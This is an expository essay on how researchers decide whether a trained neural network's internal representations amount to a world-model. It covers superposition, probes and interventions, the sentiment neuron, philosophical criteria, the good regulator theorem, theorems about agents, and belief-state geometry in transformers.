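# Which internal representations count as a trained model's actual world-model

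## The question, and how a trained network holds information

In AI research, a world-model is structure inside a system that corresponds to part of the world and that the system uses to produce its outputs. Researchers disagree about the conditions. The idea is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody writes their contents by hand. Engineers choose the architecture, data and training procedure, but they don't specify what the network learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Even so, researchers can often read facts about the world from a network's internal activity. Which of those internal states, if any, amount to the network's own model of the world?

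"The model's view of the world" can mean at least three things. The first is the designed theory, a written account of the domain that the designers hope the network will learn, such as Newton's laws, the rules of Othello or a street map. The second is the model's self-description, the text a language model outputs about its own knowledge, reasoning or internal states. The third is the learned structure, whatever organisation training produced inside the network, and in particular the internal states that produce its answers.

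What a network learns can differ greatly from its designers' theory of the task. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but in that set the photographs that included a ruler were more likely to show malignant lesions, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The learned structure was therefore at least partly about rulers, although the designers' theory was about lesions. The network couldn't produce text, but if someone had attached a caption-writer trained on dermatology textbooks, the captions would have mentioned irregular borders and uneven colour while the classification still depended on the ruler.

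Language models show a milder version of the same split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is but, when they have to use one, make the kind of mistakes that a person who knew the definition would not.

The question matters in practice for two reasons. The first is predicting when a model will fail out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike its training data. Mitchell describes a system that played the Atari game Breakout with great skill until experimenters moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, and its performance collapsed. Its scores on the normal game did not indicate that this would happen, but someone who knew that it relied on particular patterns of pixels and had no internal representation of a paddle could have predicted the collapse. The second reason is deciding whether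 to trust a model's explanations. If one process produces the model's answer and another produces its explanation, then asking the model is a poor way to check it.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a particular input. The world state, meaning the facts behind a particular input (such as the position on a game board), can only appear in the activations, because the weights are the same for every input. Anything like a general law has to be stored in the weights, and its effect can be seen in how one set of activations leads to the next.

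A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In basic training, it is given text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is much larger when that probability was very low. The procedure repeats this over an enormous amount of text without ever giving the model a map of France.

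Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the text passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at a single position. Write h₀ for the vector that stands for the token at the start, and a and m for what the attention and the MLP of each layer add. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after three layers is

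h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃).

Each layer can read the whole residual stream and add to it. A later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it.

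### Features as directions, and why they overlap

In language models, a single coordinate of these vectors, or a single neuron, seems to rarely stand for one recognisable thing. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic.

So the usual unit of analysis is the feature, a direction in activation space whose strength tracks some property of the input. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite this result in *Toy Models of Superposition* as one of the findings that led them to think of features as directions, here "gender" and "royalty". To measure how strongly a feature is present, one takes the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding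 up the results.

Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including properties that networks spread across several interacting subspaces. They also define "feature" more strictly than many people do, by requiring that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. That definition partly decides in advance which representations count as a world-model, so it is safer to start from the looser sense, in which a feature only has to track a property.

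How many features fit in a layer? If the directions must be exactly at right angles, a space of n dimensions holds n of them. If they only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, and its price is interference. With directions w of length one and feature strengths f, reading off feature i gives

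reading of i = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all the other features j.

The second term is noise from every other feature that happens to be active and whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair overlaps by −½. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the sum is zero, so no method could distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active.

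The trick is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn it through training alone. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

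Large language models may do the same, but this is less settled than the vocabulary suggests. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites as direct evidence the millions of features that researchers extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activation vectors have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. The extraction tool, a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers set the dictionary's size beforehand, so the number of features depends partly on their choice. It also depends on how they count. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports 21,000 active dictionary entries but only 5,600 "effective" features when rare ones count for less.

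Barez and colleagues add that such tools can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because rotating two perfectly separate features by 45° makes every neuron respond to both, as Shi and colleagues point out. Superposition occurs in toy networks and probably in large ones, but anyone looking for a world-model should treat its presence in large networks as a working assumption.

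### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. Suppose a network has learned to continue lists of taxi directions, and a researcher wants to know whether it tracks the taxi's location. They run the network on thousands of rides, save the residual-stream vector at some layer each time, and label each vector with the taxi's true intersection. They fit the probe on some of the rides and test it on the rest. If it predicts the intersections well on the test rides, the vectors carry information about the taxi's location.

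That doesn't establish that the network uses the information, as van Duijn and colleagues stress. A poor score also doesn't establish that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with two features stored in a single number. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1, and each is active independently with a small probability p. A probe with a ReLU is wrong only when both are active, so it accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variation in each feature, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear probe accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in the number always comes from the other feature.

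An intervention tests for use more directly. The researcher edits the activations during a run and watches what happens to the output. In the version known as activation patching, the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in", and partway through, the researcher swaps in one saved activation from the first run. The measure of success is how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back:

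effect = (patched − unpatched) / (original − unpatched).

In an invented example, "Paris" has probability 0.90 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.70 after the swap, so the effect is (0.70 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.77. An effect near 1 indicates that the swapped activation was more or less enough by itself to carry the relevant information.

### What people mean by "world model"

The oldest relevant use comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. In his account, the organism translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the results back into events.

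Craik held that a model must have a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. It need not look like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations of different frequencies, and the result closely follows the height of the tide. Craik also held that every working model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it models. A network that makes some errors could therefore still contain a model in his sense.

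Engineers use the term "world model" for a component they build on purpose. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that plays a car-racing game and has three separate parts. A vision module of about 4.3 million parameters compresses each frame into a code of 32 numbers. A memory module of about 422,000 parameters takes the current code and the agent's action and predicts a probability distribution over the next code. These two modules make up the world model, which learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving. A controller with 867 parameters chooses the steering, acceleration and braking.

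With the full world model the agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. A controller trained with access to the vision module alone averaged 632 and wobbled off the sharper corners. Ha and Schmidhuber could run that comparison easily because they knew where the model was. They had built it as a separate part and could simply leave it out. (What each of the 32 numbers stood for was another matter, since training had settled that.)

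A world model can be inaccurate even when it is built deliberately. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained an agent for the shooting game Doom entirely inside a learned simulation of the game. The agent scored well in the simulation, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as "playing the model, not the game", because an agent trained this way exploits the quirks of the network that simulates its world.

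Robotics and video generation still use the term in this engineering sense. Even in these fields, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

The remaining, contested sense is structure that appears in a network nobody trained to build a world model. The best-known candidate is a small transformer trained only to predict legal Othello moves. Researchers could recover the board from its activations. Mitchell quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who holds that when a large language model learns to predict the next word in many texts, it is learning a world model. Other researchers attribute such models' performance to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store.

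Mitchell describes the range between those positions with a scale borrowed from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which uses the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can compute what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. In 2025 Mitchell thought that language models had things resembling maps and perhaps orreries, but knew of little evidence that they had detailed causal simulators.

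A network of this kind has no separate world-model module to inspect or leave out. If it has a world-model, that model is somewhere in vectors that every layer writes to, probably overlapping with many unrelated features, and perhaps in variables that no person would have chosen. Researchers have to decide what would count as finding it before they can look for it.

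## Criteria for calling an internal representation a world-model

Probes can recover many kinds of information from a network's activations, so a definition of "world-model" has to specify which kinds count. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition precise enough to test. Roughly, an internal state contains a world-model if a simple function can recover from it a simplified version of the world that produced the input. They consider only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work.

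### Two routes to the same model

Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and the network turns the image into commands for the motors. Write α for the process of observation, X for the input it produces and Y for the network's output. Now cut the network at some layer, so that a first part f₁ computes the activations Z and a second part f₂ computes the output from them:

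W –α→ X –f₁→ Z –f₂→ Y

The model M is much simpler than the room. Here it is the robot's position on a floor plan. Someone with a tape measure could go straight from the room to the floor plan, and φ₁ stands for what that person does. The other route runs through the camera and the first part of the network, after which a probe g reads a position from the activations. Z contains the world-model M if the two routes agree:

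φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Real networks rarely match a world-model exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and how good it must be depends on the context. If the match is only approximate, they hold that the world-model explains part of the network's behaviour and that cruder heuristics may explain the rest.

So far the definition excludes nothing. If g is the sum of all the activations, and φ₁ is defined as "whatever that sum comes to when the camera looks at this room", the equation holds by construction, and even a network with random weights has a "model" of the room. Restricting φ₁ alone doesn't help much, because a complicated enough g can do the computation itself. For example, if g were a second large network that could calculate the robot's position from the camera image, it could also calculate it from activations that merely copied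 the image. Its success would mean only that the image contained the information and the first network hadn't destroyed it.

Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of "simple" functions chosen in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, or the values of single neurons. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because a living room isn't a mathematical object. They fall back on any function a person can reasonably understand, which in practice often means labels people assign. They admit this is vague, but they don't dwell on another consequence. If a network organised the world in variables no person could describe, it would fail the definition, however accurate those variables were and however much the output depended on them.

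### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues take their main worked example from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues used an LSTM with 4,096 units, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running state forward. They trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without labels for which reviews were favourable. Yet one unit's value after reading a review separated positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

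In the definition's terms, W is the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, X is the text and Y is the next character. M is the writer's sentiment, φ₁ is a human label, and g reads the value of one neuron. The label and the neuron's value agree on about 92% of the film reviews, so the neuron approximately meets the basic definition. Li and colleagues then add conditions to rule out trivial cases.

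A world-model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Otherwise the first part of the network needn't have done anything. The sentiment neuron passes easily if "simple" means looking at a single coordinate, since no single character of a review reveals its sentiment. Its case is weaker if "simple" also covers classifiers that use short word sequences. Radford and colleagues report that a standard classifier using sequences of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the neuron. The comparison is indirect, because the classifier was trained to predict the correct label, whereas the condition concerns reproducing the neuron's value. Counting word sequences is also itself a computation on the raw text. Still, most of what the neuron tracks could be recovered from short word sequences, and whether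 it counts as learned depends on how one describes the input.

Word co-occurrence statistics pose the same problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues point out that simple linear summaries of these statistics already contain rough versions of relations such as that between a country and its capital. They therefore hold that finding a linear map of the world's geography inside a language model isn't enough to show that the model learned one.

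One warning comes from Takens's theorem, a result about systems that change over time. Suppose that n numbers describe a system's full state and that an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive records contains a complete, smooth copy of the state, though the copy may be stretched and bent. For example, the state of a ball rolling at constant speed is its position and velocity. If the observer records only positions, the velocity per step is the latest position minus the one before, so the input already contains velocity as a linear function of two entries. If a researcher trains a network to predict the next position and then finds velocity in its activations, the network may only be passing its input along.

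Some such findings are still informative despite the theorem. It guarantees a copy that may be bent, which a linear probe might not be able to read. If a linear probe can recover the original variables from the activations but not from the window of observations, the network has at least straightened the copy out. Li and colleagues suggest a related check, which is whether the probe does as well on a random transformation of the input.

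A world-model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. (The word is also commonly used for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate meaning.) The condition excludes unsurprising findings, in which the task forces the result. For example, if engineers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, sentiment will predictably be represented just before the output. The sentiment neuron meets the condition because its network's output is a prediction of one character. The condition doesn't test whether a representation is real, so a network can fail it and still have a good world-model. If engineers trained a network to report a taxi's position, an accurate internal representation of that position would fail even if the output depended on it entirely.

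The *causal* condition concerns use. Imagine that Z has two halves, that the world-model is in the first half and that f₂ reads only the second. A probe would find the model, and the model would have no effect on anything. A model is *causally complete* if M alone determines the output, so that f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues think this may be achievable for small networks trained on problems such as modular arithmetic, and they don't expect anyone to find a complete world-model inside ChatGPT. The weaker causal condition asks only that M determine some aspect of the output that varies. With h for the function that extracts this aspect,

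h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

Correlation alone can satisfy this equation on ordinary inputs. Negative reviews tend to continue negatively, so the neuron's value and the tone of the next sentence would agree even if the network ignored the neuron. That's why Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input would produce. Radford and colleagues ran a similar test by fixing the neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote. The network produced favourable reviews at 1 and unfavourable ones at −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews contained praise (one opened with "Great little item"). So the neuron has a causal effect on the tone of the text, but it isn't causally complete, because sentiment doesn't determine the next character.

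Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and found that a classifier using the remaining units labelled sentiment almost as well, or sometimes better. A classifier given a hundred randomly chosen neurons also did better than one given only the sentiment neuron. These results don't overturn the experiment with the fixed values, because they show what a classifier can read from the network, not what the network uses when it writes. They are evidence, though, against treating one neuron as the only place where the network stores sentiment. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in more recent language models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment information, and that interventions on this direction affect behaviour.

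Finally, a world-model is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. The LSTM was trained only on product reviews. It had no clear advantage over other methods on a dataset of opinions that weren't reviews, and Radford and colleagues suspected that it was insensitive to things that matter in reviews of businesses, such as hospitality and atmosphere. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, researchers should report the range of inputs on which a finding holds.

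### Structure that a system exploits

Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem for longer. Many start, like Craik, from structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with things in the world so that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. The usual example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings.

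Correspondence alone is a weak criterion because correspondences are very easy to find. We can pair any fifty neurons that have different activation levels with any fifty cities by matching the most active neuron to the warmest city, the next to the second warmest, and so on. The neurons' order by activation then matches the cities' order by temperature exactly, and a different pairing would match their order by population. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, concludes that a correspondence can help determine what a system's states represent only if the system uses it.

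Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models and divides "use" into two requirements. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relations among the internal states. In Shea's example, the colour of neurons fails this requirement. Slight differences in hue might happen to mirror something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, requires the system to do better at its task because the relations match the world. Distances among a frog's brain states might happen to match the distances among asteroids in a faraway galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances among its own states, the match wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

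The main difficulty with language models is that activations that match the world may also match patterns in text. For example, a model's activations for the names of similar colours are somewhat similar, but people also use those names in similar contexts. The model might therefore use a correspondence with word usage, and the match with the colours could be a side effect. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the world and word usage differ. Text probably mentions Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra, the capital. A researcher could edit the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then separately edit them to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which edit helps the model more.

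Williams judges whether an edit helps by how the model was trained. Next-token prediction rewards only likely text, so for a model with no other training, an edit helps if it makes the predictions more probable. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people were likely to write. Many models are also fine-tuned on human preferences, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Williams argues that this rewards answers partly for being true, which makes truth part of the standard.

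I-dotting aside, that last step looks too quick.

Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too. Fine-tuning selects for what raters believe, which matches the truth only as far as they are well informed.

A model trained only to predict could still use real facts as an intermediate step. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capitals and then distort them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that prediction alone may produce states that are about the world in limited domains. Williams considers this an open empirical question and finds the existing experiments incomplete. In one of them, pushing a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates made it worse at naming the city's country. The experimenters did not compare this with the effect of disrupting the activations' correspondence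 with word statistics.

### The capacity to be wrong

A representation must also be capable of error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain this with a frog example. Flies usually trigger a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. We can call the response to a bee a mistake only if we can say what the state is for. Millière and Buckner look for that purpose in the history that selected the state, which for a network is mainly its training.

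Li and colleagues' equation does not treat mistakes as a separate case. When the probe's reading differs from the world, the two routes disagree, and this counts against the presence of a model. They describe M as a kind of homomorphic image of the world, meaning a simplified copy that preserves its structure. Writing about scientific models in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, Pero and Suárez (2016) argue that homomorphism can't account for misrepresentation.

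The gap matters for the sentiment neuron, which misclassifies nearly 8% of film reviews. When an angry customer writes a sarcastic review full of praise, a positive reading is wrong if the neuron's function is to track the customer's feelings, but correct if its function is to track the tone of the text. Training rewarded only the prediction of characters, so the second interpretation is at least as plausible. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but their conditions don't rule out that it is a model of the text.

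Once a theory specifies what a state is for, researchers can test whether the state misrepresents something. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. A researcher can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations, then edit them to encode "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If the probe reads "plural" and the edit changes the verb, this is good but not conclusive evidence that the model got the verb wrong because it had represented the subject as plural.

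### Maps, orreries and simulators

The criteria above don't require a model that can be run forward. That ability separates orreries and simulators from maps on the scale in Andreas's 2024 talk *Language Models as World Models*, which ranks structures by how many questions they can answer and how much work their users have to do. Each step up the scale has greater requirements. A simulator, for example, needs much more computation than an orrery and a more detailed description of the starting conditions. Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries during ordinary text generation, and somewhat higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

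Mitchell sets a stricter standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The world-models she considers central to human understanding are compressed, capture causes, and can be run to make predictions. The sentiment neuron is compressed, but its single number does not represent what makes a customer angry or what the customer will do next. It therefore fails her standard, though it largely meets Li and colleagues'. No further experiment on the neuron would settle that disagreement, because the two definitions have different requirements.

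Mitchell also points out that a map or an orrery is useful only to someone who can read it. Inside a network, only the rest of the network can use a representation. So the amount of processing that later layers must do to use it partly determines what kind of model it is.

### A lookup table that plays tic-tac-toe

A program could play tic-tac-toe without ever losing by storing a best reply to every possible sequence of moves. The table would be easy to store because there are fewer than a million sequences. If the program also gave the same reply whenever two sequences led to the same position, would it have a model of the game?

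Definitions that look only at behaviour, the approach of Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give little reason to say no. Li and colleagues discuss a similar table and think it unhelpful to call it a model. Their basic equation, though, lets it in. Let Z have one coordinate for each row of the table, set to 1 for the row in use and 0 for the others. A linear function can then convert the row into the board, because it can store a separate board for every row. The table fails on the "learned" condition. Write the input as one number for each combination of turn and square, equal to 1 if that move happened and 0 if it didn't. Then, with +1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for an empty square,

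contents of a square = (sum over odd turns) − (sum over even turns).

The board is a linear function of the list of moves, so the table has added nothing.

Williams's conditions exclude the table for a different reason. If someone shuffles the rows and updates the index, the program plays exactly as before, so nothing in the program is sensitive to relations among the rows. The table ranks below a map on Andreas's scale because it answers only one kind of question and someone had to work out every answer beforehand. It also fails Mitchell's standard because it is not compressed and cannot be run.

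These views lead to different verdicts if we change the program so that it first uses the moves to fill in a board of nine squares and then looks up a reply to that board. The program now has an internal board, editing that board changes the reply, and good play depends on the board matching the real one. This is enough for causal completeness, and the program plausibly meets Williams's conditions too. Andreas could call the board a map of the current position. The program still fails the "learned" condition, because the sum above is unchanged, and Mitchell's standard, because it can't play out a game in advance.

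Language models are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a network can fall anywhere between a lookup table and a simulator, and we can't tell where from good performance alone.

### A checklist

1. **Reading:** Can a simple function recover some property of the world from the activations, and who chose the property?
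2. **Input:** Could an equally simple function recover it from the input?
3. **Output:** Did the training task demand it directly?
4. **Use:** Does editing the state change the output in the way that a change in the world would, and how much of the output does it affect?
5. **Rivals:** Does the match with the world explain the model's success better than a match with something else, such as word statistics?
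6. **Error:** When the model makes a mistake, does the internal state contain the corresponding mistake?
7. **Range:** On which inputs does all this hold?
8. **Power:** Does the structure give only the present state, or can the network also use it to work out what happens next and what would happen if something were different?

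## What mathematical theory says a good predictor or agent must contain

Applying these criteria means examining the internals of one network at a time. Some theorists have instead tried to prove that anything that performs well enough must contain a model of its surroundings, whatever it is built from. The proofs hold, but each uses "model" and "contain" in its own sense, and what it establishes depends heavily on that sense.

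### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some system, as a control tower responds to the movements of aircraft. An event s and a response r together fix an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by entropy:

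H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. They assumed that the events have fixed probabilities and that the regulator's response can depend on the event.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the response with the more common outcome would make the outcome frequencies more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them leaves the simplest optimal regulator, which has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby called it a model because its actions are the system's events passed through a mapping, and they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

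This is a very weak sense of "model". If one response works for every event, the mapping can send every event to that response, so a regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*. Low entropy also means only that outcomes don't vary, so a control tower that permanently grounded every plane would count as a perfect regulator.

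The theorem has even less bearing on trained networks, which are rarely optimal and almost never the simplest system that would do the job. Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. Their theorem also constrains only which response goes with which event, not what happens inside the regulator, and it doesn't require the regulator to predict anything.

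### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result. They assume that the world has a finite number of states and that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They also assume that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities, so it can be run forward to predict future states.

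The agent receives a goal and picks actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("get to the kitchen eventually, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step") or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ limits how far the agent may fall short of optimal.

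Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7, a number the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter offers the robot a choice of two goals, each involving ten pushes. The robot achieves one if the door opens at most r times, and the other if it opens more than r times. Each goal starts with a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals which one it is pursuing. If r is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is about 0.35, so an optimal robot pursues "more than 6". If r is 7, the chance of "at most 7" is about 0.62, so the robot switches. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter can infer that the unknown probability is near 0.7. More pushes give a more precise estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole set of probabilities.

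For an agent that isn't optimal, the switch can come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is still at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), it is about 0.21, but if the agent maintains that rate on goals of depth 900, the bound is again about 0.07. Even a poor agent must therefore contain accurate information about the world if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about that transition.

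The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an optimal agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent must pick the best action, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to work.

One experiment applied a simplified version of the procedure to agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

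Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world-model. They note that this doesn't prove the agent uses the model to plan. The model also might not be stored anywhere in the agent as a separate thing.

An agent could be nothing but a huge table listing a first action for every goal. The experimenter could find the 0.7 by looking for the row where the action changes, although no row contains that number. The procedure used by Richens and colleagues compares the agent's choices across many goals, and each choice comes from a separate run. The information has to be somewhere in the system as a whole, most plausibly in the weights, but no single set of activations has to contain it, so a probe could fail to find it even in an agent that satisfies the theorem. This conflicts with their argument that a capable agent's activations must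 encode a world model because the policy is a function of those activations.

The recovered model is also guaranteed to be accurate, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent instead acts nearly optimally by the standards of its own model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors.

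*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below ½, and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals require knowledge only for the first move, which is in effect a bet on the value of P. After that, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time and will keep coming back to the door. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed counted, and that it does fail in some worlds if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true states. The theorem is therefore less surprising than the paper's title suggests, since an agent that reliably wins bets about the world's probabilities must carry information about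 them.

### Belief states

During pretraining, a language model only predicts the next token and has no goals to choose between, so a different body of theory applies. Suppose the data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible signal at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the signals so far.

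Take a process with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9, and it emits a signal, "a" or "b", that matches the state with probability 0.8. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees "a" moves to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Before the next signal the process may have switched, so the belief drops to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

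A second "a" raises it to

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

If the second signal had been "b", the belief would have fallen to about 0.42. It would be below 0.5, even though the observer would have seen one signal of each kind, because the more recent signal counts for more. The belief is a single number that contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

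A belief state is a probability distribution over possible world states, so it can leave the true state uncertain. In the example, the ideal observer's best guess about the hidden state is still wrong one time in five after one signal, and a probe for the true state would do no better on a perfect predictor. Finding a belief inside a network can also be unsurprising. If q is the belief just before a signal, the probability of "a" is 0.2 + 0.6q, so any network that outputs the right probability has already computed the belief, up to a shift and rescaling.

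In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on the process's output and fitted a linear map from its final residual-stream vectors, of 64 numbers each, to the probabilities of the three states. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input and fitted the map again, every point landed in the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just a product of the regression.

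In Mess3, though, differences between beliefs closely follow differences between next-token predictions, much as in the two-state example. The paper's other process is more informative because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. The predicted geometry appeared in the activations of all layers combined, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs far better (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token.

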